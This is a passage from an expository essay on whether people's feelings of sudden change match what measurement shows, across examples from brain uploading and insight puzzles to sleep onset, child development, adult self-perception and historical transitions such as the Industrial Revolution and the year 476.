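Chalmers also considers uploading that leaves the brain intact. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom he calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both seem to remember Dave's childhood, and both may feel that they have been Dave all along. But they are two different beings, so they can't both be identical to Dave, and at least one of them would be wrong to feel this way. Coseru credits the philosopher Susan Schneider with a similar point, that a duplicate can have the same sense of continuity as the original. So feeling continuous with someone is not enough to be that person.

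Feeling discontinuous doesn't prove that someone has become a different person. Klein's patient D.B. said he wasn't really the same person as before his heart attack, but nobody would conclude that he had died and someone else had taken over his body. If a surgeon convinced a man that he was Napoleon, the man would also be wrong.

In ordinary life the feeling is still good evidence. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, so when a woman clearly remembers eating breakfast yesterday, she is almost certainly the person who ate it. But a memory can be wrong about what happened. Parfit imagines a climber who is unconscious after a fall and later learns what his companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards, he seems to remember hearing the shout himself.

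People can also feel continuous across a real gap in consciousness. The traveller to Mars feels as if he wakes a moment after pressing the button, although about an hour has passed and his old brain no longer exists. If survival required an unbroken stream of consciousness, he would be dead and the man on Mars would have no way of noticing, but nobody would survive dreamless sleep either.

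## Are falling asleep and sudden insight as abrupt as they feel?

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist William James proposed that a seemingly sudden religious conversion may complete a long preparation outside awareness, during which motives and half-noticed experiences develop until the result suddenly becomes conscious. On this view, converts feel an abrupt change because they are aware of only the last step.

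This is hard to test on converts, because they usually tell their story long afterwards, and almost anyone who looks back for early doubts will find some. But researchers can follow people as they solve a puzzle or fall asleep, and put their reports on the same timeline as other measurements.

Puzzles also offer a small-scale version of James's preparation. Torrance-Perks (1997), in *The Incubation Effect*, quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who gave up on some questions in arithmetic and went to the seaside. While he was walking there, an answer came to him with "brevity, suddenness, and immediate certainty". Experiments on whether such breaks help have given inconsistent results. One team found a benefit from a 20-minute break but not from a 10-minute one, another found a benefit only for less able participants, and a third only for more able ones. Torrance-Perks notes that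 one could conclude that people remember only the breaks that worked. Two of her own experiments gave some support to the idea that mental activity related to a problem continues for a while after a person stops attending to it.

### How an insight feels as it approaches

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate how close they felt to an answer while they were still looking for it. When prompted every 15 seconds, participants marked a line that ran from "cold" to "hot". Some of the problems were classic insight puzzles. One asked how a prisoner could escape from a tower with a rope half as long as he needed by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The answer is that he split it lengthwise. Another was a version of the lily pond problem, in which the solver has to say when the doubling lilies cover half the lake.

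The first experiment, with usable data from 19 people, compared five insight puzzles with five problems that people normally solve in steps, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers. The second, with usable ratings from 39 students, compared insight puzzles with school algebra. In both experiments, people's ratings of how close they felt to the answer rose gradually on the ordinary problems, but rose less on the insight puzzles before they found the answer.

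The difference was real but modest. The researchers ranked each person's correct solutions by how steeply the ratings had risen and correlated the ranking with problem type. The correlation was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.35 means that when we compare an insight puzzle and an algebra problem solved by the same person, the ratings rose more steeply for the algebra problem about two times in three.

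The students were also bad at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Beforehand, they ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings correlated with later success at 0.40 for algebra but at 0.08 for insight puzzles, which is indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles and solved 34 per cent. Other students' success rate on a puzzle predicted whether a student would solve it much better than the student's own feeling did.

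In an earlier experiment, Metcalfe had people rate how close they felt to a solution every ten seconds, on a ten-point scale. In 78 per cent of correct solutions, the ratings rose by no more than one point before the answer. Ratings tended to rise more gradually before wrong answers, so a steady feeling of getting closer can be a sign that the answer will be wrong.

These ratings show that the solution often arrives without warning, but not whether the thinking that produced it was also abrupt. Flat ratings could mean that the person was making no progress or that they were making progress without noticing. An answer that took ten seconds to become clear could also fall entirely between two ratings and look like a sudden jump.

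Later results are mixed. According to *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, warmth rose more abruptly for riddles people solved with an "Aha!" experience than for those they solved without one. But in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to explain 32 short videos of magic tricks, and the experiment found no difference in warmth between insight solutions and others. People were more confident in the insight solutions, which were also more often right.

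Researchers disagree about what counts as an insight. They often rely on judgements people make after solving a problem, so they learn how sudden the solution seems to someone who already knows the answer. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, complain that the definition is circular, because insight problems are the ones that produce an "Aha!" and the "Aha!" is the sign of an insight. Metcalfe and Wiebe suggested counting a problem as an insight problem for a person if that person's ratings stayed flat and then jumped. Researchers could then agree on which solutions to study, but the claim that insights feel sudden would be true by definition.

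### Getting closer without knowing it

Kenneth Bowers and colleagues tried to observe progress that the solver couldn't feel. In their 1990 experiments, people had to find a single word that fitted a list of 15 clues, which appeared one at a time. *The Accumulated Clues Task (ACT)* (Löffler and Topolinski, 2023) describes the procedure. Each of the 16 lists began with 12 words that people rarely associate with the answer and ended with three somewhat more common associations. Participants guessed after every clue, marked guesses that seemed promising, and continued until they were convinced they had the answer. On average, they needed about ten clues.

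Participants' guesses got closer to the answer without their realizing it. Someone looking for "door" might guess "paper", then "wall", then "window". Bowers and colleagues concluded that the mind gradually gathers evidence for a pattern, and that people become aware of the pattern only late in the process. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* relates this to the idea that information becomes more and more organized until it reaches some kind of threshold and the conclusion can enter consciousness.

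In two other tasks, people also had some of the answer before they were aware of it. Bowers and colleagues showed people sets of three words. In some sets, all three words went with a fourth, as "bell", "step" and "frame" go with "door". According to Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, people who couldn't find the fourth word could still reliably pick out the sets that had one. In experiments for a University of Waterloo thesis, *What you don't know can help you*, people who failed to identify objects in degraded pictures then did better at completing words related to those objects.

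The evidence from the clue lists is less conclusive than it seems, though, because every clue gave participants new information. Even someone reasoning consciously should have made better guesses as the list went on. The prisoner's puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, so gradual progress on the lists doesn't show that people make gradual progress on that puzzle.

Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten people make guesses unrelated to the answer until, at some clue, their guesses suddenly become close to it. If one person makes this leap at the third clue, another at the fourth, and so on up to the twelfth, the group's average closeness will rise by a tenth of the total increase with each of these clues, even though nobody improved gradually.

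Löffler and Topolinski found signs of such leaps when they gave 100 people a new German version of the task, with 20 lists. Most lists had one or two critical spots where many people found the answer. For the word "factory", the spot came near the start, with "chimney", "brick" and "corporation". People who missed the answer there became much less likely to find it at all, even though later clues were closer to it. If everyone had moved steadily towards the answer, those later clues should have helped them more. The researchers tentatively suggest that the clues at these spots reorganize a person's whole idea of the list, but they also mention that people who missed the answer may have lost motivation or followed a wrong idea.

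In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern separated a discovery from awareness of it more directly, by giving children arithmetic problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 and asking after each one how they had solved it. A child can do the sum or notice that the fives cancel, which is much faster. Children's solution times showed that they used this shortcut before they could report it. A child might answer almost at once and still say that they had added five and then taken it away.

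The suddenness here is partly in the process itself, because a child who stops calculating has changed methods, and solution time drops as a result. The child's awareness of the shortcut comes later and may also seem sudden, but it is a separate event. Some children, however, may have known what they were doing but found it hard to put into words, or thought the adults expected them to calculate. Solution times are therefore more reliable evidence of when the method changed than the children's explanations are of when they became aware of it.

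There is fairly good evidence that many of the insights in these experiments enter awareness suddenly. Whether the thinking behind them is sudden seems to depend on the task, and it also depends on what one means by preparation. Zander and colleagues describe Wagner Dodge, a firefighter caught by a blaze in Montana in 1949, who suddenly thought of burning a patch of vegetation and stepping into the ashes. He had never heard of an escape fire, but he had known for years that fire needs fuel. His knowledge had built up gradually, but the idea itself may still have formed suddenly.

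### The brain's approach to sleep

Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, measured the transition from waking to sleep. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and calculated about 50 features of the signal, such as the strength of slow waves, in overlapping six-second windows. If each feature is one dimension of a space, the state of the brain at any time is a point in that space. They located the point typical of a person's first ten minutes of sleep and called the distance from it the sleep distance. They dated sleep onset conservatively, from the first full minute of stage N2, the stage after the lightest sleep.

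Their main sample was 1,011 people in the United States, with an average age of 69, who had slept at home with electrodes on. The average sleep distance stayed fairly level until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then dropped abruptly in the last few minutes. Averaging probably didn't create this drop, because combining drops that happen at slightly different times makes the average smoother, as with the ten guessers. Individual drops may therefore be steeper than the average.

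This drop is a good candidate for an objective discontinuity on the time scale of an evening. On the scale of seconds it isn't a jump, because the windows start three seconds apart and dozens of readings fall within the drop. Whether there is a jump also depends on what is measured. The researchers measured how fast the brain's activity was changing overall, in any direction, and found no burst, only a slight slowing of less than 10 per cent. But the direction did change, as activity that had been wandering began to move towards sleep.

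### A gradual cause with a sudden effect

Li and colleagues think the drop is a fold bifurcation, in which a gradual change in a cause makes a system's resting state disappear. A simple equation shows how this works:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and r is an outside pressure that pushes x upwards. The system can rest only where dx/dt is zero. When r is 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, like the bottoms of two valleys, and a system pushed slightly away from either one returns to it. The state at 0 is unstable, like the ridge between the valleys, and the smallest push sends the system down one side or the other.

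Suppose the system starts at −1 and r rises very slowly. The lower valley becomes shallower, and its bottom moves to about −0.79 when r is 0.3 and about −0.63 when r is 0.38. The ridge moves towards it, and they meet at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, when r reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Beyond this value there is no lower resting state, so x moves to the upper one, near 1.15. x moves only about 0.42 while r rises from 0 to 0.385, then another 1.73 after the next tiny increase in r.

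The system still passes through every value on the way, so on a fine enough time scale the change is fast but continuous. Unlike the chance of ice on the skating town's lake, though, the state changes much faster than its cause. It also doesn't change back when the cause does. The system returns to the lower state only when r falls all the way to −0.385.

Sleep could plausibly work like this because brain cells that promote waking and brain cells that promote sleep inhibit each other. The more active group suppresses the other while the pressure to sleep slowly builds. In a fold bifurcation, a gradual increase in pressure causes a sudden change of state. The senior researcher, Nir Grossman, therefore draws too sharp a contrast when he calls the process "a bifurcation, not a gradual process" in the Nautilus article *Falling Asleep Is More Like Plunging Off a Cliff Than We Thought*.

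The same distinction applies to James's converts. Suppose a man's dissatisfaction with his life grew steadily for ten years, and his beliefs changed in one evening. Calling his conversion "gradual underneath" would correctly describe his dissatisfaction but not his beliefs. The arithmetic shows that a long preparation doesn't prove the suddenness was only in a person's awareness, though it doesn't show that conversions or insights follow this equation.

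### How strong the evidence for a tipping point is

The equation predicts warning signs before the drop. As the lower valley becomes shallower, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, about ten times as long when r is 0.38 as when it is 0. Each reading should then resemble the one before it more closely, and the readings should vary more overall. Li and colleagues found both effects. When they moved the supposed moment of sleep onset to halfway through the time each person took to fall asleep, the pattern disappeared, so their method doesn't find a tipping point everywhere it is applied.

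A curve based on a fold bifurcation explained 96 per cent of the variation in the average sleep distance. For individuals, it explained 69 per cent on average. The individual figure covers only the 603 people for whom the fitting worked and who stayed reasonably well asleep for the first ten minutes, so it leaves out many restless sleepers, for whom the transition may have been less clear.

The tipping point came 4.5 minutes before sleep onset in the average curve, but about two minutes before, on average, in the individual curves. Within one brain, it tended to come slightly earlier at the back of the head than at the front. In 71 per cent of people, the tipping point came while the standard scoring system still classed them as awake.

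The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare their curve with those of other models, and some other steep curve might fit just as well. They also didn't measure the pressure r directly. One feature of the EEG closely resembled the pressure the model implied, but they warn against treating that feature as the drive to sleep. The drop is therefore better established than the claim that a fold bifurcation causes it.

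They then tested following the process in real time, using 267 nights from 36 younger people. With the sleep point from one of a person's nights, they tracked that person's distance on other nights with what they call an average accuracy of over 0.95. This figure is a cosine similarity, which measures whether two series have the same shape, not the share of predictions that were correct, so it can be high even for a poor prediction. If someone's distance is 7 for nine-tenths of the evening and 3 for the last tenth, a forecast of no change scores 0.98.

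Predicting when the tipping point will occur is a harder test. The predictions were 49 seconds late on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of more than two minutes. Nautilus reports this as predicting the moment "within 49 seconds", but late and early errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about 28 per cent of the predictions would be within 49 seconds. The method gave no valid prediction on 13 per cent of the test nights. Still, locating the moment to within a few minutes from one earlier night is impressive.

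### What the sleeper notices

Li and colleagues suggest that their results support the sensation of "falling" asleep. People who were further from sleep at bedtime reached the tipping point longer before sleep began, much as an object dropped from higher up takes longer to land. But the recordings include no reports from the sleepers, so they can't show what anyone felt while falling asleep.

People woken shortly after the first signs of sleep often say they were still awake. Someone could therefore pass the tipping point, enter light sleep and, if a noise woke them, deny having slept. An earlier team tried to track the loss of responsiveness by having people squeeze a ball each time they breathed in as they fell asleep. This gives a more continuous record than waking them, but Li and colleagues point out that the task itself may disturb the process. The task also measures only whether people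 respond, not whether they believe they are awake.

People who sleep through the night can judge how suddenly they fell asleep only in the morning, when they remember lying in bed and then waking up. They remember little in between, so they would have the same impression if their brain activity had drifted steadily towards sleep for an hour. Falling asleep does seem to involve an abrupt change in the brain as well as a break in awareness, but feeling that it was sudden is poor evidence of the change in the brain.

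## Do people notice how much they change as they grow up and grow older?

Nobody can describe themselves falling asleep as it happens. Growing up should be easier to follow, since it takes years and other people are watching, but observers can still mistake a gradual change for a leap, or a series of leaps for a gradual change.

### The vocabulary spurt

Many toddlers seem to start talking all at once. *Once toddlers grasp some simple words, real jabbering starts* (Neergaard, 2007) describes a "word spurt" in which a toddler's vocabulary explodes, "seemingly overnight". Psychologists believed in the spurt too. According to one popular textbook, toddlers first learn one to three words a month and later 10 to 20 a week. Many researchers thought the change came when a child knew about 50 words, and some explained it by a "naming insight", in which the child suddenly realizes that things have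 names.

In *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (2004), Ganger and Brent accepted that word learning gets faster in the second year, but asked whether it switches from a slow stage to a fast one or speeds up gradually. Earlier researchers had usually counted a spurt when a child passed some threshold, such as ten new words in two and a half weeks. But every child must pass that threshold at some point to know 60,000 words by the age of 18, and a child might pass it by learning a dozen animal names on one trip to the zoo.

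Ganger and Brent used lists of words that parents had written down every day. For each child, they compared the rate of learning, in new words per day, with the number of words the child already knew. If there are two stages, the rate should follow an S-shaped curve:

rate = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))).

Here x is the number of words the child knows, a is the rate in the fast stage, c is the vocabulary at the middle of the switch, and b sets how sharp the switch is. In one of Ganger and Brent's illustrations, a is 1.9, b is 0.25 and c is 45. With these values, a child learns about one word a week when they know 35 words and about twelve a week when they know 55. Ganger and Brent compared this S-shaped curve with a quadratic, which can get steeper but can't switch between two levels. They counted a clear spurt only if the middle of the switch fell between 20 and 90 words and the child's data were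 at least 100 times as probable under the S-shaped curve as under the quadratic.

In a true vocabulary spurt, the rate at which a child learns words would rise suddenly, so a chart of total vocabulary would bend sharply but not jump. If the rate rose steadily, the chart would also seem to speed up suddenly at some point, which is why Ganger and Brent looked at the rate instead of the total.

Of the 20 children in their main sample, each from a different pair of twins, four had a clear spurt and one was a borderline case. They then reanalysed data on 17 children from an earlier study, whose researchers had found a spurt in 13 of them, and found one clear spurt and one borderline case. They found no spurt in the diary data for a girl called Keren, whom other researchers had often cited as an example. Altogether, five of the 38 children had a clear spurt and two were borderline. Spurts weren't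 much more common when they looked only at nouns or followed children up to 150 words.

A child whose learning sped up suddenly could still fail this test if there were too few readings. For one child in the earlier study, the S-shaped curve explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in the rate and the quadratic explained 97.5 per cent. By Ganger and Brent's formula, it would have taken 13 readings with that difference in fit to reach odds of 100 to 1. The child didn't reach 10 to 1, which implies six readings at most. There were so few because the researchers had recorded progress only every two and a half weeks. The twins' daily records are better evidence. For 11 of the 20 twins, the best S-shaped curve had no switch between 20 and 90 words.

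Word learning can speed up without any insight. Suppose a toddler makes steady progress on every unknown word at once, and 10 words take one month to learn, 20 take two months, 30 take three and 40 take four. The toddler will learn 10 words in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and 40 in the fourth, without getting any better at learning. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) simulated this with 10,000 words whose difficulty followed a bell curve. Every word gained one point per step, and the simulated child learned a word once that word had enough points. In one example, the child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600, more than eleven times as fast.

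The speedup requires only that children learn many words in parallel and that there are fewer easy words than hard ones. Learning still sped up when McMurray made each learned word hinder learning the rest, and when he based difficulty on how often 2,000 common words occur in real speech. The model doesn't rule out a naming insight in some children, but it removes the main reason for believing that all children have one. It also produces a slowdown once most words have been learned, which nobody had yet looked for in children.

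### Learning to stand

Even standing, which seems more likely than talking to begin on a particular day, doesn't always do so. Adolph and colleagues asked parents in 11 families to record 32 motor skills every day, including standing for three seconds without holding on. One baby stood every day after the first time, while another switched between days of standing and days of not standing 21 times over several weeks.

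The second baby was more typical. The researchers had 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one baby, and only 15.7 per cent of them showed a single switch. The rest showed between 3 and 72 switches, with an average of about 13. When the researchers kept only one day's entry a month, nearly all the back-and-forth disappeared from the records.

They explain standing as a threshold outcome, like ice forming on a lake. Babies keep trying things at the limit of their ability, so a baby whose balance is slowly improving will stand for three seconds on a good day and fail on a bad one. Once its balance is good enough even on bad days, the baby stands every day. This is plausible, but the diaries recorded only whether a baby had met the standard, so they don't show how smoothly balance improved.

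Thinning the records also shifted the estimated start dates of skills. With one observation every 30 days, the estimates were off by 15 days on average, usually because they were too late, and by 109 days in the worst case. Even if a baby switches cleanly from not having a skill to having it, a monthly observer will see the change about two weeks late on average. For the baby with 21 switches, the start date also depends on what counts as starting. The parents might record the first time the baby stood, while the researchers wanted the date when the baby could stand reliably, which they put at 501 days.

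These parents were unusually careful observers. In eight of the families they were professors or doctoral students, and most had experience of recording behaviour. Another family gave up after three months because keeping the diary was too gruelling. Most parents have no such diary and must rely on memory, or perhaps a date in a baby book.

### Growth in bursts

Length seems to be the opposite case. A baby's growth chart is a smooth curve, but frequent measurements suggest that the baby grows in bursts. In *Saltation and stasis*, Lampl, Veldhuis and Johnson (1992) measured 31 healthy infants during their first 21 months and reported that the infants grew in bursts of 0.5 to 2.5 centimetres, separated by 2 to 63 days without measurable growth. They estimated that infants spend 90 to 95 per cent of the time not growing.

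Babies grow by an average of about 0.7 millimetres a day in their first year, so a one-centimetre burst equals two weeks' growth. A burst that happens within a day is an objective discontinuity on the scale of days, though it would not be visible on a yearly chart. But Lampl and colleagues measured only three of the infants daily. They measured 18 twice a week and ten once a week, so in those infants a burst could have lasted several days. Adolph and colleagues point out that weekly measurements also show fewer, larger bursts than daily measurements do, with longer pauses between them.

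A more basic problem is that babies wriggle while being measured, so an apparent growth burst may be measurement error. Suppose a baby grows steadily by 0.7 millimetres a day, and measurement error gives the difference between consecutive days' readings a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. About one day in 60 will then show a gain of at least 5 millimetres, but a gain of 10 millimetres will be extremely rare. Measurement error can therefore explain small bursts more easily than large ones, at least if the measurements are that accurate.

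The disagreement reached the journal *Science* in 1995, in an exchange between Claudine Heinrichs's group and Lampl's called *Patterns of human growth*. Some researchers proposed settling such questions with the distribution of daily gains, which should have a single symmetrical hump if growth is steady with random error, but a second hump or a long right tail if growth comes in bursts, because a few days would have large gains. Johnson, Veldhuis and Lampl (1996) replied with *Is growth saltatory?*, which examines the limitations of this test.

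A single hump in the distribution of measured daily gains doesn't prove that growth is steady, because measurement error can hide bursts. Suppose a baby grows by one centimetre on one day in fourteen and not at all on the others. If the error in each day's measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, the days with bursts will stand out clearly. If it is 5 millimetres, the two humps will merge into one, and more than a third of the apparent gains of at least a centimetre will be errors on days without growth.

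Better instruments help more than better statistics. Adolph and colleagues report that Lampl's group implanted a sensor across the growth plate of a lamb's shin bone, which took a reading every 167 seconds for three weeks without anyone having to hold the animal still. About 90 per cent of the growth happened while the lambs were lying down, though they spent only a little over half their time that way. This is good evidence that bone grows unevenly within a day. But a baby who grew mainly while lying down could still grow by similar amounts every day, so the experiment doesn't show by itself that human infants go for weeks without growing.

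The 2021 review *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature* still calls growth in bursts contentious, and says that almost all studies of children's growth ignore the possibility. Other researchers who measured children almost daily have described a mixture of pauses, leaps and continuous growth. Growth seems to be less smooth than the charts suggest, but it isn't safe to conclude that every healthy baby doesn't grow at all on nine days out of ten.

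### Who could have noticed?

A baby may notice a growth spurt by bumping into things. Lampl's website, Growing Up Human, describes infants who keep trying to walk under a table they no longer fit under, and who become clumsy because their arms and legs are suddenly longer. These infants have to adjust, but they may not know that they have grown. A toddler who can barely talk may well notice more than anyone finds out, since even older children can use a new arithmetic shortcut before they can report it.

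Adults can't tell us how sudden the changes of early childhood felt, because most remember little or nothing from before the age of about three. Psychologists call this childhood amnesia. By that age, children have learned to stand, learned their first few hundred words and grown faster than they ever will again. An adult who says "I suddenly started talking when I was two" is almost certainly repeating what a parent said, which is an outsider's view rather than the adult's own memory.

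Parents have a better chance of noticing, though some of what they see is poor evidence of a leap. The website also mentions that trousers and shoes that fit yesterday can suddenly be too small, but this can happen even when a child grows steadily. If a foot grows by a millimetre a month in a shoe with eight millimetres to spare, the shoe will fit for eight months and then start to pinch. The parents would be just as surprised as if the foot had grown overnight. Similarly, a child who clears the table by a millimetre one week can hit it the next.

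A yearly visit to the doctor shows only a child's total growth for the year, and the child may not have grown by the average daily amount on any day. According to the university newspaper Emory Report, researchers who relied on yearly measurements believed that children never grew by more than a millimetre a day.

A grandmother who visits every few months sees a toddler's progress differently from the parents. Suppose she visits after the first and fourth months in the example where the toddler learns 10, 20, 30 and then 40 new words a month. She finds that the child's vocabulary has grown from 10 words to 100, and may well call it an explosion. The parents heard the child pick up the same 90 words over three months. They would have had to keep count to notice that the child was learning ten more new words each month than the month before.

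She is also likely to find that a baby who couldn't stand on her last visit now can, while the parents have watched the baby sometimes succeed and sometimes fail for weeks. When a baby grows in bursts, though, she visits too rarely to detect them, and only someone who measures the baby every day could.

### Expecting the future to be quieter than the past

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some adults how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and asked others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age studied, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported, as if they thought they had mostly finished changing.

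Some people notice that they have changed but may assume they have finished changing. A woman of thirty might laugh at the music she loved at twenty and still expect to love her current favourites at forty.

However, the comparison involves different people, and those who are now forty may have changed more in their thirties than today's thirty-year-olds will, perhaps because they lived through a harder decade. The gap between memory and prediction also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose people really change by two points on some scale between thirty and forty. If thirty-year-olds expect two points and forty-year-olds remember three, the predictions are right and the memories are exaggerated. The students who took a useless study skills course made this kind of mistake when they remembered being worse beforehand than they had been.

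Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson compared their personality results with a survey that had tested the same Americans twice, about ten years apart. They concluded that people do underestimate future change, and that exaggerated memories therefore can't explain the whole gap between remembered and predicted change. This evidence is more convincing than memory and prediction alone, but two tests of the same person will usually differ a little even if the person hasn't changed.

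This can matter a great deal when researchers add up changes in both directions. Suppose a man's true score stays the same for ten years, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. His scores at the start and end will differ by about 0.56 points on average. If he predicts no change, he will seem to have underestimated the change by 0.56 points, although his prediction is right. Researchers have to allow for the unreliability of a test before they use it to correct what people say about themselves.

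Repeating the original survey with new people can confirm that the gap exists, but it can't show whether the error is in people's memories or their predictions. To find out, researchers would have to ask people for a prediction, test them several times over the following years, and then ask the same people how much they thought they had changed.

### Feeling stronger after a trauma

People often say that a serious illness or a bereavement changed them for the better. They may feel closer to others or more aware of their own strength. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, and they usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people afterwards how much the event changed them.

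It is hard for a woman who has had an accident to say accurately how much it changed her friendships. She must compare how close she feels to her friends now with how close she felt before, and then decide how much of the difference the accident caused. The answers on the standard questionnaire also range only from no change to a great deal of growth, so she cannot report that she has got worse.

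In *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) checked such answers. They gave a large group of students questionnaires about things like relationships and meaning in life, and repeated them some weeks later. Some of the students had gone through a traumatic event in between, so the researchers could compare how much these students thought they had grown with how much their answers had changed.

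Students who reported a great deal of growth were generally no more likely to have improved on the questionnaires than those who reported little. Students who felt they had grown also tended to have become more distressed since the first questionnaire, while those whose answers had improved tended to have become less distressed. Perceived growth seems to have been partly a way of coping, since students who reported more of it also tended to try to see the event in a positive light.

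The study challenges the use of perceived growth as a substitute for measurements from before the event, but it doesn't show that nobody grows after a trauma. The students had only weeks to change, and people who look back after ten years may have more real change to report. The students' two sets of questionnaires were also self-reports, and random errors in them weaken any link between measured change and perceived growth.

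One explanation is Ross's idea that people reconstruct their past from theories about change. Many people believe that suffering makes you stronger. Someone who believes this and has suffered may conclude that they were weaker before. The growth may also seem sudden because the event that caused the suffering was sudden.

### Dating and measuring a personal change

A woman of forty might say that she became much more confident when she changed jobs at thirty. She probably has the year of the job right, because a new job has a definite start date. Whether her confidence changed then is much less certain. She may have been growing more confident since she was twenty-five, and have applied for the job because of it.

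Her answer is even weaker evidence of how much she changed. She can describe her present confidence fairly well, but "much more" also depends on her memory of herself at twenty-nine, and her beliefs about how people change can make her remember being more or less confident than she was.

One rating from before the job and another from after it would be an improvement, but they could easily differ by half a point by chance. With four ratings before and four after, and independent errors of the same size as in the earlier example, the average difference due to chance would fall from 0.56 points to 0.28. To find out when she changed, she would also need ratings spread over the years before and after the job. If these rose within a month or two, she could say when she became more confident, but if they rose evenly from age twenty-five to thirty-five, there would be no such date, even if she clearly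 remembers the new job as the turning point.

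## What did people living through historical transitions notice?

People can be wrong about when their society changed, just as a woman who thinks a new job made her confident may be wrong about when she changed. Accounts written during a transition may differ from those the same people give thirty years later, and both may differ from what economists or archaeologists have since measured. Britain's Industrial Revolution, the end of the western Roman Empire and the fall of communism in Europe show how much these accounts and measurements can differ.

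### Average incomes and lost trades

Britain's average income rose gradually during the Industrial Revolution, although the name suggests a sudden change. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that output per head grew by about half a per cent a year or less between about 1760 and 1830, much more slowly than earlier historians had thought. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they started as too small a part of the economy to raise the average much. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later rebuilt the national accounts back to 1270 in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They revised many details and found that the country was already getting richer well before 1760, but they didn't find a sudden take-off either.

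Income growing at 0.5 per cent a year takes about 139 years to double. Over a working life of forty years it rises by 22 per cent, and the price of bread could change by more than that from one harvest to the next. Nobody at the time had national income figures, so a worker could have noticed the trend only in his own wages and what they bought.

Average income can rise slowly while some people become much poorer. Suppose everyone in a country starts with the same income. Over five years, one worker in fifty loses half of it because a machine can now do the job, and everyone else's income rises by 0.7 per cent a year. Average income still rises by about 0.5 per cent a year. Something like this happened to Britain's handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed in the early nineteenth century as too many people took up the trade and power looms spread.

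The railways changed travel just as unevenly. Suppose forty towns are each ten hours from the capital by coach, and each year one more town gets a railway, which cuts its journey to three hours. Each town's journey shortens by seven hours in a single day, but the average for all forty falls by only ten and a half minutes a year for forty years. On a smaller scale, the puzzle solvers' separate leaps made their group's progress look gradual in the same way.

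### What the economists expected

Some of the best observers in Britain didn't expect growth to last. The historian E. A. Wrigley pointed out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought a shortage of good land must eventually limit growth. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and Malthus and Ricardo wrote in the following decades.

Wrigley argues that this was a reasonable belief about what he calls an organic economy, in which nearly all energy and raw materials come from plants and animals. Land in such an economy has to supply wool, timber and food for horses as well as food for people. An ironmaster who burns charcoal needs woodland, which can't also grow wheat, so making more iron eventually makes bread more expensive. Coal removed this limit because it contains energy from plants that grew millions of years ago. An ironmaster who burns coke, which is made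 from coal, needs hardly any land for fuel.

People can notice a change without foreseeing where it will lead. Smith began The Wealth of Nations with the division of labour in a pin factory, and in 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on whether machinery harms workers, but neither saw that growth could continue for centuries. Their mistake differs from the exponential growth bias that psychologists find in the laboratory, because they had a reason to expect growth to level off, and it had done so in every earlier economy they knew about.

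By 1860, the novelist William Makepeace Thackeray was sure that the railways had made a break with the past. In "De Juventute", a humorous essay about his youth, he compared people who had lived before the railways to Noah and his family coming out of the ark, and he put stagecoaches in the same lost age as knights in armour and Druids. He was 49, and had been 19 when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. The essay is good evidence of how the change seemed to him thirty years later, but it doesn't show what he thought in 1830, when he couldn't have known how many more lines would follow. Younger readers, who had grown up with trains, had no memories of coaching days to compare with the present.

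The American historian Henry Adams dated his own break even more precisely. He wrote in his autobiography that by May 1844 a new railway, the first Cunard steamers and the telegraph had suddenly cut him off from the eighteenth century. He was six at the time, so he must have worked out most of this later. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams also looked for a way to measure the change, and in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. If Wrigley is right about energy, coal was a sensible thing to measure. But coal extraction rose much more steeply over the period than income per head did, and neither measure shows what happened to individual workers such as weavers.

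### The year 476

Schoolbooks date the end of the western Roman Empire to 476. That year Odoacer, an officer of the barbarian troops in Italy, killed the general Orestes and sent Orestes's young son, the emperor Romulus Augustulus, into comfortable exile near Naples. No western emperor ruled in Italy again. Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, asks who first decided that this was the end of the empire, and finds no comment on the event's significance by anyone living in the west at the time.

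People in Italy had good reason not to see the events of 476 as the end of the western empire. Nine men had held the western throne in the previous 21 years, and several times there had been no emperor at all, once for about a year and a half. An Italian in the winter of 476 couldn't tell whether this vacancy was permanent. Julius Nepos, the emperor Orestes had driven out in 475, was still alive across the Adriatic in Dalmatia, and Odoacer minted coins in his name. The Roman senate told the eastern emperor Zeno that one emperor was now enough for both halves.

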